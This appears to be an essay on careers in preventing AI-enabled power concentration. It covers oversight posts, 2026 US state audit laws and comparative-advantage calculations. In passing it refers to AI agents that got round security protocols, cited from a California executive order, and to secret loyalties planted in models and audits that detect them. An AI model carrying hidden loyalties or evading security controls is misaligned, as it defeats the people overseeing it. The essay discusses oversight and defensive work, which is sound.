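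Measures that work as intended can also have bad side effects. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, imagined a well-meaning company that secretly built its AI to shut down if a government used it to stage a coup. Audits that caught every secret loyalty would catch this one too, and so remove a check on the government. An AI tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help plotters.

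One careless person can undo the work of many careful ones by spreading a dangerous idea, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Suppose each newcomer independently has a 2% chance of doing serious damage this way. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 15% with 8 newcomers and about 87% with 100. The 2% is invented, and good supervision might make the real figure far lower, but the example shows why someone could think a problem is badly neglected and still not want a hundred beginners to start on it next month.

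The supply of good judgement therefore also limits growth, and it can allow fewer newcomers than the other three limits do. A supervisor could make up for a newcomer's poor judgement only if the supervisor's own judgement is good. If only 2 of the 4 supervisors in the smallest field could recognise a dangerous publication, the field could safely give sensitive work to only 4 newcomers, even though it had time to supervise 8.

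Judgment about what not to publish is also hard to test for. An employer can ask a candidate to train a model or draft a clause and look at the result, but a good decision not to publish has no visible result. This pushes employers towards people they already know, which keeps the field small and may exclude the former officials and lawyers with the most experience of handling sensitive information.

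80,000 Hours recommends choosing work that power-seekers would find hard to use, and doesn't conclude that the field should stop growing. Transparency measures and alignment audits, for example, help someone plotting a coup much less than a detailed model of how to carry one out. Newcomers could do a lot of this safer work without being trusted with the details of an attack. 80,000 Hours also recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

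Hadshar's example weakens this answer somewhat, since audits were supposed to be among the safer options. But a company that wanted its AI to refuse to help with a coup could say so openly in the model's specification, and an auditor would have no reason to remove the rule. The company would lose only the element of surprise. The worry about government oversight of companies is more serious, because a rule that protects against one group can strengthen another.

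The limit on judgement therefore affects some tasks much more than others. A beginner probably can't do much harm by measuring how often an audit finds a planted loyalty, but could by publishing a scenario about how a named general might take over. The scenario is also easier to start without a supervisor, because it takes less time and needs no computing budget.

### Do early entrants matter most?

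Many people would argue that a shortage of defined tasks is a reason for more people to join a field, because it needs people who can work out what to do. Ten people who join now could create work for a hundred later, so they would contribute more than people who join an established field late and do tasks that already exist. On this view, *T* is low because too few people have entered, so it makes no sense to wait for it to rise by itself.

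The recent history of secret-loyalty research gives this view some support. Ordinary machine-learning researchers had little to work on before the first research agendas appeared, but now there is enough for MATS to run a stream on the subject. A handful of early entrants seem to have made it possible for many more people to contribute. The map of the field is a more modest attempt to help technical people do the same, though there is no evidence yet of how many did.

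In a 2017 post, a recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, argued that work on AI strategy was stuck because its main questions were tangled and poorly defined. He thought that untangling them could create work for dozens or hundreds of other people, but that very few people could do it, and that the only good sign that someone could was having done it before. He advised most others, however able, to build up their skills and wait. He later withdrew his endorsement of the post.

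Readers at the time raised two objections that apply equally to power concentration. One was that some chances to influence policy might last only a few years, so people should start on something and learn from the results instead of waiting for clear questions. The other was that clever people with no experience of an institution will invent theories about it that an insider could refute in minutes. If the second objection was right, the best person to define a task in defence procurement is a procurement officer rather than a brilliant generalist, and a young field should recruit officials before graduates.

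A newcomer's effect on the field depends heavily on who they are. Suppose an experienced specialist has a 20% chance of producing an agenda that would provide work for ten people, and a recent graduate has a 1% chance. On average, the specialist adds 2 places to *T* and the graduate adds 0.1. If the graduate also takes half of a supervisor's available time, the field may lose more from their arrival than it gains from their chance of producing such an agenda.

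New tasks also help only if the field is short of tasks. Ten well-described projects create no jobs if nobody will fund or supervise them. But defining tasks can help raise the other two limits, because funders find it easier to pay for a specific proposal than for a general worry, and a good agenda can attract supervisors from neighbouring fields. In a field this small, one person who can define a task, explain it to a funder and supervise two juniors raises all three limits.

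The case for early entry is therefore strong for a few people and weak for most. It is strongest for someone who knows an institution from the inside, can work without a supervisor and knows when to keep quiet. A graduate without these advantages might still test whether they are an exception by spending a few weeks turning one vague heading in Longview's list into a project, then asking an experienced person whether they would assign it to someone.

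## Jobs in governments, companies and civil-society groups

Work on power concentration may be able to use far more people than its specialist organisations employ, because people could do some of it in jobs that already exist. For example, an inspector at the Defense Department could check who can command its drones, and a lawyer at an AI company could add a limit to a government contract. 80,000 Hours similarly advises most people to bear the risk in mind, especially if they work at an AI company or in AI governance, because new policies and technologies often affect who holds power.

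But however important a post is, its holder adds very little capacity unless they can choose what to investigate, know what to look for and have time to do the work.

### Congress and its auditors

Staff on a congressional oversight committee can choose which contracts to read, which officials to interview and what questions to suggest to members. Hearings and subpoenas usually need the chair's approval, so what the staff can achieve depends heavily on who won the last election.

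Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027 they will run the committees that oversee a Republican president, which gives them a strong motive to investigate. They and outside groups have signalled an interest in AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, exports of Nvidia's chips to China, and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, which is the closest of the three to power concentration.

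The staff may have more discretion than before, but not necessarily more time. Lau and colleagues list promised investigations into data centres, online platforms, satellite internet and much else. A select committee on AI could have its own staff, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. House caucuses have no staff budget of their own, so this work will fall to people who already have jobs in members' offices. One of the caucus's three leaders is a Republican, which could help keep oversight from becoming purely partisan.

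Committees can also direct other people's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had more than 3,000 employees in the early 2020s, and does most of its audits because a committee requests them or a law requires them. One well-written request about military AI could occupy several experienced auditors for months. The auditors can examine an agency's records and publish recommendations, but can't make the agency follow them. Forethought also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. That would create new posts rather than use existing staff, as a GAO request does.

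### Inspectors general, military lawyers and procurement officials

Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. Their offices together employed about 14,000 people in the early 2020s, several hundred times the number who work on AI-enabled power concentration. An inspector general can open an audit, subpoena documents and publish findings, but can't order an agency to change.

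Most of these employees work on subjects such as benefit fraud and overcharging by contractors. The few who could examine military AI also have limited independence. By law, the Defense Secretary can stop the department's inspector general from conducting an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. This power could well cover an audit of a plan to misuse autonomous weapons. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

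Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is lawful, but commanders make the decision. Lawyers also review new weapons before the armed forces acquire them, to check that they comply with the laws of war. That check doesn't cover whether one general could use a thousand of the weapons against the legislature. A military lawyer who wanted to assess that risk would probably need a rule that made it part of the review, and would also need superiors who tolerated the question. In February 2025 the US Defense Secretary dismissed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

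Normally, only a contracting officer can commit the US government to a contract. The officer can refuse to sign one that lacks a compulsory clause, but other officials usually write the technical requirements, and the officer can't set national policy on who controls drones. The Defense Department's acquisition workforce is well over 100,000 people, including engineers, testers and many who never buy any AI. A single compulsory clause could change what hundreds of them do, but few people can write that clause and get the department to adopt it.

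### Boards, compliance teams and engineers

A company's directors can dismiss the chief executive, order an outside investigation and restrict who has access to a model. A compliance officer can check access records and report a problem to the board, but is less protected, because senior managers can often overrule or replace them.

Even directors may have less discretion in practice than on paper. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so. The dispute wasn't about using AI to seize power, and the directors may have had good business reasons to change their minds. Still, the episode is worrying for anyone relying on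 a board to resist a chief executive whom the government supports.

Engineers at AI companies can refuse to build something. Forethought proposes a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would agree on uses of AI they won't support and enforce those limits by boycott. It suggests individual pledges, to avoid problems with competition law. The coalition would be modeled on the Federation of American Scientists, which contributors to the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. Forethought believes the federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

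A pledge takes hardly any working time, so thousands of people could in principle contribute this way without leaving their jobs. Forethought takes their high salaries as a sign of bargaining power. That power would shrink if AI systems took over their work, so the coalition would be most useful if it formed early and got the limits into contracts or law while companies still needed its members.

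### Civil-liberties litigators

A litigator at a civil-liberties group can choose which cases to bring or support and what to argue. Alan Butler, for example, runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court cited his brief in *Riley v. California*, where it unanimously protected mobile phones from warrantless searches. Such a ruling binds police across the country, and few jobs give one lawyer as much influence over how the state can use technology.

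But a lawyer needs a client who can show harm, and secret programmes make this hard. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Someone an AI system had put on a secret list might have the same difficulty.

Litigators are also busy. Since December 2025, EPIC has contested repeated federal attempts to override state AI laws. Most of those laws have little to do with coups, but whether they are overridden will affect how much work AI auditors have.

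### New work for auditors and board committees

Several laws and agreements from 2026 could create jobs in checking what AI companies do. Their status in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Status | Work it could create | Connection with power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from 2028 | Independent audits of the largest developers | Direct in part, because it covers tampering by insiders |
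| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | Registering auditors and enforcing their independence | Indirect |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations only | Compulsory testing by licensed auditors | Mixed, because some would reduce the risk and one could add to it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor and a board committee at each of six companies | Slight, because it is mostly about safety in general |

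The Illinois law is the most important for power concentration. It applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and pay independent auditors to check every year that they follow it. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists what the framework must cover, including how the company governs itself, manages risks from its own internal use of AI, and protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders. Such changes could include planting a secret loyalty in a model.

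The companies write the frameworks, though, and auditors mostly check whether a company follows its framework. If a framework doesn't limit what the chief executive can do alone, an auditor may have nothing to object to. The redacted summaries will be public, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the full reports will go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. That is better than an audit that only the chief executive sees. Both offices will need people who can understand the reports, and state posts like these rarely require a federal security clearance.

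The total number of audit jobs is probably small. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of audits will grow more slowly than the number of models because the law requires audits per company. The inputs to the following estimate are all invented. If eight companies each need 12 auditors for three months a year, that is 24 full-time equivalents. If a quarter of their work concerned insiders and internal governance, 6 of the 24 would be working on power concentration. Even five times as many auditors would be a small profession.

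It isn't clear who would get the jobs. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor said that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards. TechNet has an interest in lighter rules, but its objection is reasonable, because an auditor without a standard has no defined task. The legislature had already delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, and writing a standard before then would be useful work.

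California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must register under AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for what is being audited at the company in the previous 12 months. Those rules make it harder for a company to get a favourable report, but they also exclude some of the people who know its systems best. Licensed accountants automatically meet some of the requirements, which gives accounting firms an early advantage.

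A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors seek a higher, government-approved status. Courts may consider an audit under this law if someone sues the company over harm from a model, so some companies may buy audits voluntarily. An executive order in September 2026 brought several deadlines forward. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the registry's opening, so auditors should confirm the date with the state. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents that got round security protocols. These are mainly general safety concerns, but the same auditors could look for secret loyalties if asked.

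In November, the state went further and published recommendations, including compulsory independent testing, that need legislation to take effect. One asks California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep the companies happy. Assigning auditors would reduce this pressure and stop executives from choosing lenient ones. California might also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These measures would help outsiders notice if a small group was gaining a dangerous lead.

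The proposed emergency shutdown power could itself be used to concentrate power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it. A governor could conceivably use this power against a company whose models were helping the governor's opponents. The proposal does limit officials to the least restrictive effective measure and requires an investigation after each order. A lawyer worried about power concentration could usefully work on this clause, even though its purpose is safety.

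The White House accord of 29 September promises the least. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each of the six companies is to have an independent board committee that receives reports from the company's internal team and an outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't set a single testing method or provide for a common government-appointed auditor. The accord focuses on computer security and on biological and chemical threats.

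Six committees with, say, four directors each would have 24 seats, and existing directors could fill most of them. But the committees could matter more than one would expect from their size if companies gave them records of how senior executives use unreleased models. The accord, as publicly described, doesn't require this, so a corporate-governance expert would have to persuade each company separately. A federal task force on AI could also propose something different in its report, which is due around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

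Congress could still remove some of the demand for auditors that state laws create. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's two sponsors outlined a new version on 19 November that would leave stricter state laws in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the dispute on 2 December, when there was still no comprehensive federal law. The Illinois audits are therefore likely but not certain, which matters to anyone planning a career around them.

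### Why outsiders find government posts hard to enter

Most American federal jobs and nearly all security clearances are open only to citizens. Applicants can't get a clearance in advance, because an agency or contractor has to sponsor them. The investigation can take many months. Military lawyers need a law degree, a licence to practise and an officer's commission. Most congressional staff have to live in Washington.

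The job advertisement lists these requirements, but not the unwritten knowledge of government that policy employers also want. Employers interviewed by MATS recommended putting people directly into congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, and MATS concluded that this is far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. The employers also said that successful candidates can work with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes. Even a clever paper on military command doesn't show whether its author has these abilities.

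Fellowships are the usual way round the problem. TechCongress, which puts technologists into congressional offices, has placed more than 100 people since 2016, or roughly ten a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar fellowship that also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. These placements aren't permanent jobs, and few fellows choose all their work. If one TechCongress fellow in ten spent the year on oversight of government AI, the programme would add about one person a year to power-concentration work. It may add more later, since former fellows who stay in government can supervise others.

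People already in government don't face these barriers. They do need to learn about AI, but a committee lawyer can probably do that faster than a machine-learning researcher can learn how Congress works. Forethought suggests simple demonstrations of what AI can do, training for lawmakers and judges, and a broad coalition that includes constitutional lawyers, civil-liberties groups and defence experts. This work needs a modest number of good teachers whom officials trust.

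### How much capacity do existing posts add?

Inspectors general are a useful test because their offices are large, with about 14,000 employees. Suppose 2% of them, or 280 people, deal with AI in the armed forces, intelligence or policing. If half of those have a real say in what they examine, 140 remain, and if a quarter of the 140 have a defined task related to power concentration, 35 remain. If each could spend a tenth of their time on it, the whole workforce would contribute 3.5 full-time equivalents.

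The 14,000 is a real figure, but it includes everyone from investigators to accountants. The other numbers are guesses, and reasonable inputs could give 30 full-time equivalents or practically none. But with any plausible inputs, the contribution is a tiny fraction of the headcount, so an institution's size is a poor guide to how much power-concentration work it can absorb.

Counting hours also understates what some officials contribute. A military lawyer who spends one afternoon advising a commander to refuse an unlawful order might prevent more harm than a researcher does in a career.

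The easiest way to get more from existing posts is probably to change people's tasks or how much time they have for them, since hiring is slow and discretion is hard to grant. If Congress required an annual audit of who can command autonomous weapons, and the same 35 people could then spend half their time on it, their contribution would rise from 3.5 to 17.5 full-time equivalents without new hires. A staff member who got that provision into a defence bill would have added 14 full-time equivalents, more than the dozen or so people who may now work on power concentration full-time.

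Existing institutions can absorb far more people if that means thousands of officials, directors, lawyers and engineers each doing a little. The case is much weaker for newcomers, because most couldn't get the relevant posts soon, and somebody else would often set the priorities of those who did. The most useful recruits would be the few who can give people already in these posts a specific task and the authority to spend time on it.

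## Comparative advantage and the value of one more person

Whether someone should work on power concentration depends partly on what they would do otherwise. Under the principle of comparative advantage, from the theory of trade, a lawyer who is worse than a machine-learning researcher at both power-concentration work and alignment might still be the right person to work on power concentration, if the gap between them is smaller there.

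### Two people and two fields

Economists usually credit the idea of comparative advantage to David Ricardo. In *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy, Ricardo imagined that a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a certain amount of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both. But if each country makes its own cloth and wine, together they use 390 years of labour. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they make the same goods with 360.

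Ricardo thought the same was true of two men who can both make shoes and hats. If one is a third better at making shoes but only a fifth better at making hats, both gain when he makes the shoes and the other man makes the hats.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer could each work in either of two fields. The table gives their yearly output in invented units of progress.

| | Alignment | Power-concentration work |
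|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 10 | 4 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 3 |

If a unit is worth the same in both fields, the two produce the most, 13 units, when the researcher does alignment and the lawyer does power-concentration work. If they swap fields, they produce only 5. They produce 11 if both do alignment and 7 if both do power-concentration work.

The researcher is better than the lawyer at both kinds of work, but ten times as good at alignment and only a third better at power-concentration work. For each unit of power-concentration work, the researcher gives up 2.5 units of alignment work, while the lawyer gives up a third of a unit. The lawyer therefore has the comparative advantage in power-concentration work.

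### A rule for one person

Most people can't tell anyone else where to work, so they need a rule for their own choice. Let v_A be the value of one more unit of progress in alignment and v_P the value of one more unit in power-concentration work. Let q_A and q_P be what the person would produce in each. They should choose power concentration if

v_P·q_P > v_A·q_A

The *v* terms depend on how bad each problem is and how much the next unit of work would reduce it, while the *q* terms depend on the person. For the lawyer, the comparison is between 3v_P and v_A, so the lawyer should switch to alignment only if a unit of alignment work is worth more than three units of power-concentration work. For the researcher, it is between 4v_P and 10v_A, so the researcher should switch to power concentration only if a unit of that work is worth more than 2.5 units of alignment work.

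| Value of an alignment unit, in power-concentration units | Researcher's better choice | Lawyer's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Power concentration (4 against 3) | Power concentration (3 against 0.3) |
| 1 | Alignment (10 against 4) | Power concentration (3 against 1) |
| 2 | Alignment (20 against 4) | Power concentration (3 against 2) |
| 4 | Alignment (40 against 4) | Alignment (4 against 3) |

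The two should choose different fields whenever an alignment unit is worth between 0.4 and 3 power-concentration units. The top of that range is 7.5 times the bottom, and the range would be narrower for two people with more similar skills. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the units' actual relative value.

### Alignment can be more tractable and still be the wrong choice

Suppose the two problems are equally bad. Past work on alignment amounts to 3,000 units and has solved 30% of the problem, or 0.01% per unit. Past work on power concentration amounts to 60 units and has solved 0.3%, or 0.005% per unit. Alignment has therefore been twice as tractable on average. Suppose it is also more tractable at the margin, so that the next unit would solve 0.004% of alignment but 0.003% of power concentration.

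In a year, the researcher would solve 0.04% of alignment or 0.012% of power concentration, and so should work on alignment. The lawyer would solve 0.004% of alignment or 0.009% of power concentration in the same time, and so would do more than twice as much good working on power concentration, even though it is less tractable by both measures.

The lawyer's choice would change only if an alignment unit were worth over three times as much as a power-concentration unit. The small number of people in power-concentration work isn't enough reason for the researcher to move there. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem. If that is correct, v_P is lower than the headcount suggests, but the lawyer's choice changes only if the correction pushes the ratio past three.

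Averaging over people causes a similar mistake. The researcher and the lawyer would average 5.5 units in alignment and 3.5 in power-concentration work. A careers adviser could correctly report that people get more done in alignment on average, but still give the lawyer bad advice.

### The chance of a post, and who would have had it otherwise

So far the lawyer can walk into either job, and nobody else would have done it. To drop both assumptions, let *p* be the chance of getting a post and *r* the person's replaceability, meaning the share of their contribution that the next-best candidate would have made in the same post. The expected gain from trying for a post is then

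p·v·q·(1 − r)

Suppose several alignment organisations are advertising jobs the lawyer could do, but only one power-concentration employer is. A unit is worth the same in both fields, and the numbers are again invented.

| | Power-concentration work | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Output, *q* | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of a post, *p* | 5% | 30% |
| Replaceability, *r* | 50% | 60% |
| Expected gain | 0.075 | 0.12 |

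The lawyer is still three times as productive in power-concentration work, but alignment now looks better. The two options would be equal if the lawyer had an 8% chance of getting a power-concentration post. At 20%, the expected gain from power-concentration work would be 0.3, and alignment would be better only if one alignment unit were worth more than 2.5 power-concentration units. Nobody has published hiring odds for these posts, so a real lawyer would have to guess them, and the guess could easily determine which option looks better.

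The lawyer may not have to choose before applying. If they apply for the power-concentration post first, and for the alignment jobs only if that fails, the expected gain is 0.075 + 0.95 × 0.12, or about 0.19, which is higher than for applying to either kind of job alone. Low odds matter most when someone has to commit in advance, for example by moving to Washington or spending three years on a law degree.

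Replaceability has a longer history in career advice. MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career. 80,000 Hours used to illustrate replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon makes less difference than 100 lives saved if, as is likely, another surgeon would have taken the job and saved many of the same people.

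80,000 Hours came to think people were taking the replaceability argument too far. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the argument shows only that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks, not that it is close to zero. An employer who loses the best candidate might leave the post empty or hire someone much worse. 80,000 Hours apologised for its earlier, oversimplified version of the argument, which it feared had discouraged some people from taking valuable jobs.

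Having many applicants for a job doesn't prove that the person hired is replaceable. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports a simple simulation. If ability at the job is distributed like height, the gap between the best two applicants soon settles at about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grows. If ability is distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead, the gap can grow as more people apply, because a bigger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional.

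80,000 Hours is very unsure which description fits real jobs. Employers also misjudge applicants, which makes the true gap smaller than the simulated one. A large applicant pool still lowers *p*. Among 100 applicants whose ability is distributed like height, someone has to be about two standard deviations above average to have a 10% chance of being the best.

The number of people hired at once matters too. In the simulation with a few exceptional applicants, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best is a twentieth of the gap between the best and second best. The last person admitted to a fellowship with 120 places is therefore probably easy to replace. A former committee lawyer applying for a single post on military AI may be hard to replace, though that is a guess about who else would apply.

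The formula also leaves out what happens to the candidate who loses. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) points out that this person takes another job, which displaces somebody else, and so on. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* therefore adds back the value of whatever the displaced person goes on to do. Suppose the lawyer would produce 3 units in a post and the runner-up 2. If the runner-up finds other useful work and produces 1 unit there, the lawyer's true contribution is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If the runner-up goes back to commercial property law, it is only 1. A field with very few jobs is more likely to lose its runners-up, so it matters more there that the person hired really is better than the runner-up.

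### Do other people's choices matter?

The researcher and the lawyer could reach the total of 13 without meeting, by each taking the job where they would do the most good. They would need to think about comparative advantage only if their choices affected each other. Much of the writing on this comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others.

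80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example in which Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should work there, for a total of 11. If each job needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8, since the reverse gives 6. Dave then does research even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would produce more in outreach.

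The lawyer could end up in Dave's position. Suppose an alignment unit is worth four power-concentration units, so that the lawyer's own output is worth more in alignment, by 4 to 3. If alignment has only one post and the lawyer takes it, the researcher must do power-concentration work, and their combined output is worth 8 power-concentration units. If the researcher takes the post and the lawyer works on power concentration, their combined output is worth 43.

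The same thing can happen when two kinds of work are useful only together. For example, training an AI system to follow the law takes both engineering and legal work. If the team has no lawyer, whoever is least bad at law may have to do the legal part.

80,000 Hours faced a choice like this in its early days. It needed one chief executive and some money, and Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each considering whether to run it or to take a well-paid job and donate. They decided that Todd would be the better chief executive and that Matt could earn more, so Todd ran the organisation. This might have been the right division even if Todd, considered alone, could have done more good by earning money. But coordinating was easier for them because there were only two of them, they knew each other and they wanted the same thing. Few people choosing between alignment and power concentration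 are in that position.

For larger groups, 80,000 Hours distinguishes personal fit, which compares someone with the people who usually take a job, from relative fit, which compares them with others in their own community. Relative fit deserves more weight when jobs are limited, when the community's skills don't match its needs, and when other members will change their plans in response. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the job where one would have the most impact, then adjusting for relative fit if there is good evidence about it.

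*Doing good together* applies this to whole problems. Someone with medical training might think AI is a greater danger than pandemics but still be among the best people to work on pandemics. Even if everyone agreed on which problem mattered most, 80,000 Hours would put only about 40% of the community's people on it, partly because returns diminish, though it says this figure could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Similarly, the lawyer can believe that misaligned AI is the greater danger and still work on coups, especially if the best alignment jobs already have good people in them.

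Denise Melchin's *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018) proposes that people trade causes. In her example, Allison cares most about animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, while Bettina worries most about AI but has been an animal activist. Both causes gain if they swap. A machine-learning researcher who mainly fears coups could likewise swap causes with a lawyer who mainly fears misaligned AI.

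Melchin doubts that most people's real reason for refusing is that they won't work hard on a cause they don't believe in. She takes more seriously the objection that nobody does this, since giving up a preferred cause is risky if others won't reciprocate. That objection is much weaker for someone whose skills differ as sharply as the lawyer's. At any ratio below three, the lawyer would choose power concentration even if nobody promised anything in return.

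Ben West's *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* (2022) is more sceptical. Comparative advantage depends on what employers need and who else is available, which applicants rarely know. West describes applicants who conclude that they should stay in their jobs because they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database, when the world may have more need of a mediocre graphic designer at a good charity. West has found that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them, and thinks applicants should apply and let employers decide.

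*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a forum post about one person's experience of crowded applicant pools, gives nearly the opposite advice. Its author would be tempted to tell people who aren't confident of their fit not to apply. That might save time for a fellowship with thousands of applicants. But an employer filling an unusual job that combines military law with AI loses more if one good candidate stays away than if twenty weak ones apply.

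### Where the argument fails

No common scale exists for comparing the progress made when one person improves a method for finding secret loyalties and another gets a clause on AI logs into a defence bill. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between its own yardsticks for comparing problems "extremely uncertain", and those yardsticks are much more concrete than a unit of progress.

Part of the argument works without a common scale. An experienced alignment researcher could judge that one candidate is ten times as good as another at alignment, and a former official could judge that the same candidate is a third better at power-concentration work. These comparisons are enough to show who has the comparative advantage, but not whether both people should work in the same field. The break-even of three depends on the size of the unit. If we halved the power-concentration unit, the lawyer would produce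 six units and the break-even would become six, although nothing about the lawyer or the problem would have changed.

People also misjudge what they would produce. 80,000 Hours thinks many people systematically underestimate themselves, but cites no study. Melchin notes that people tend to compare themselves with their friends, who are often unusually good at the same things, and so miss an advantage they have over everyone else. 80,000 Hours says the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median, so these errors could be very large. Suppose the lawyer in the example has only practised family law and would produce 0.8 units of power-concentration work instead of 3. Alignment would then be the right choice if a unit of each kind of work were equally valuable.

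Outside evidence can help people judge their comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask hiring managers how much they and the other candidates would each achieve in the job, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get it. A software engineer who commented on West's post had little success with engineering applications but had won small prizes in writing contests, and wondered whether writing was the better option. A few results like these are weak evidence, but they are probably better than introspection.

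Comparative advantage can also disappear while someone is training. A reader of Melchin's post imagined someone who takes a job in operations because it is the current priority, even though they have a bigger advantage in research. A newcomer then turns out to be better at operations, and the first person finds it hard to return to research. A machine-learning researcher who started a law degree today because power-concentration work lacked lawyers would run the same risk, since experienced lawyers might fill the gap first. The lawyer in the example risks less because they have already trained.

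The total of 13 also assumes that the two people end up in the right places, but nobody assigns people to fields. If they both read that power concentration is neglected and move into it, the total falls to 7. In Ricardo's example, prices lead Portugal to make wine without anyone planning it. Salaries don't guide people this way in careers that aim to do good, because they mostly reflect a person's commercial value to an employer. Employers do some of the sorting, but each sees only its own applicants.

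Coordination works best when people know each other's plans, roughly agree about what matters and are willing to change course. Many of the officials, lawyers and company directors needed for work on power concentration have never heard of these debates and won't adjust to anyone's plans. 80,000 Hours accepts that comparative advantage may not matter in such cases. If Dave will do outreach no matter what, and outreach has room for only one person, Carlie should do research and produce 2 units, because she would add nothing in outreach. Similarly, someone choosing between alignment and power concentration should consider who is likely to take the jobs rather than the arrangement that would be best if everyone cooperated.

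Finally, the lawyer's figure of 3 units holds only if the field has room for another lawyer. Suppose a power-concentration organisation needs exactly one lawyer and five equally good ones read the table. Each would expect to produce 3 units there, but four would produce nothing and would do more good in alignment, even at 1 unit each. Lawyers can't tell from their own abilities whether they are needed, so they should ask the organisation before giving up a job where they already do some good.

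## The calculation for four kinds of career

A constitutional lawyer who turns down power-concentration work would probably go into AI governance and draft rules against misaligned AI, rather than become a machine-learning researcher. The two legal jobs take much the same skills, which is the main objection to the comparative-advantage case for sending lawyers into power-concentration work. If every lawyer were about equally good at both jobs, none would have a comparative advantage in either. The choice would then depend on how valuable and how neglected the work is, and where jobs are available.

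Funders compete for these people too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited projects on AI governance in general in its *Request for proposals*. Longview Philanthropy wanted proposals focused tightly on power concentration rather than neighbouring subjects such as AI safety. A lawyer who can draft AI legislation could apply to either.

### Choosing between two jobs that need the same skills

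Suppose a lawyer would produce the same output working on misalignment or power concentration, and be equally easy to replace in either job. Output and replaceability then cancel when we compare the expected gains, p·v·q·(1 − r), leaving the chance of a post and the value of a unit of work. If the lawyer has a 20% chance of a post on misalignment and an 8% chance of one on power concentration, they should try for power concentration only if a unit of that work is worth more than 2.5 times as much as a unit of work on misalignment.

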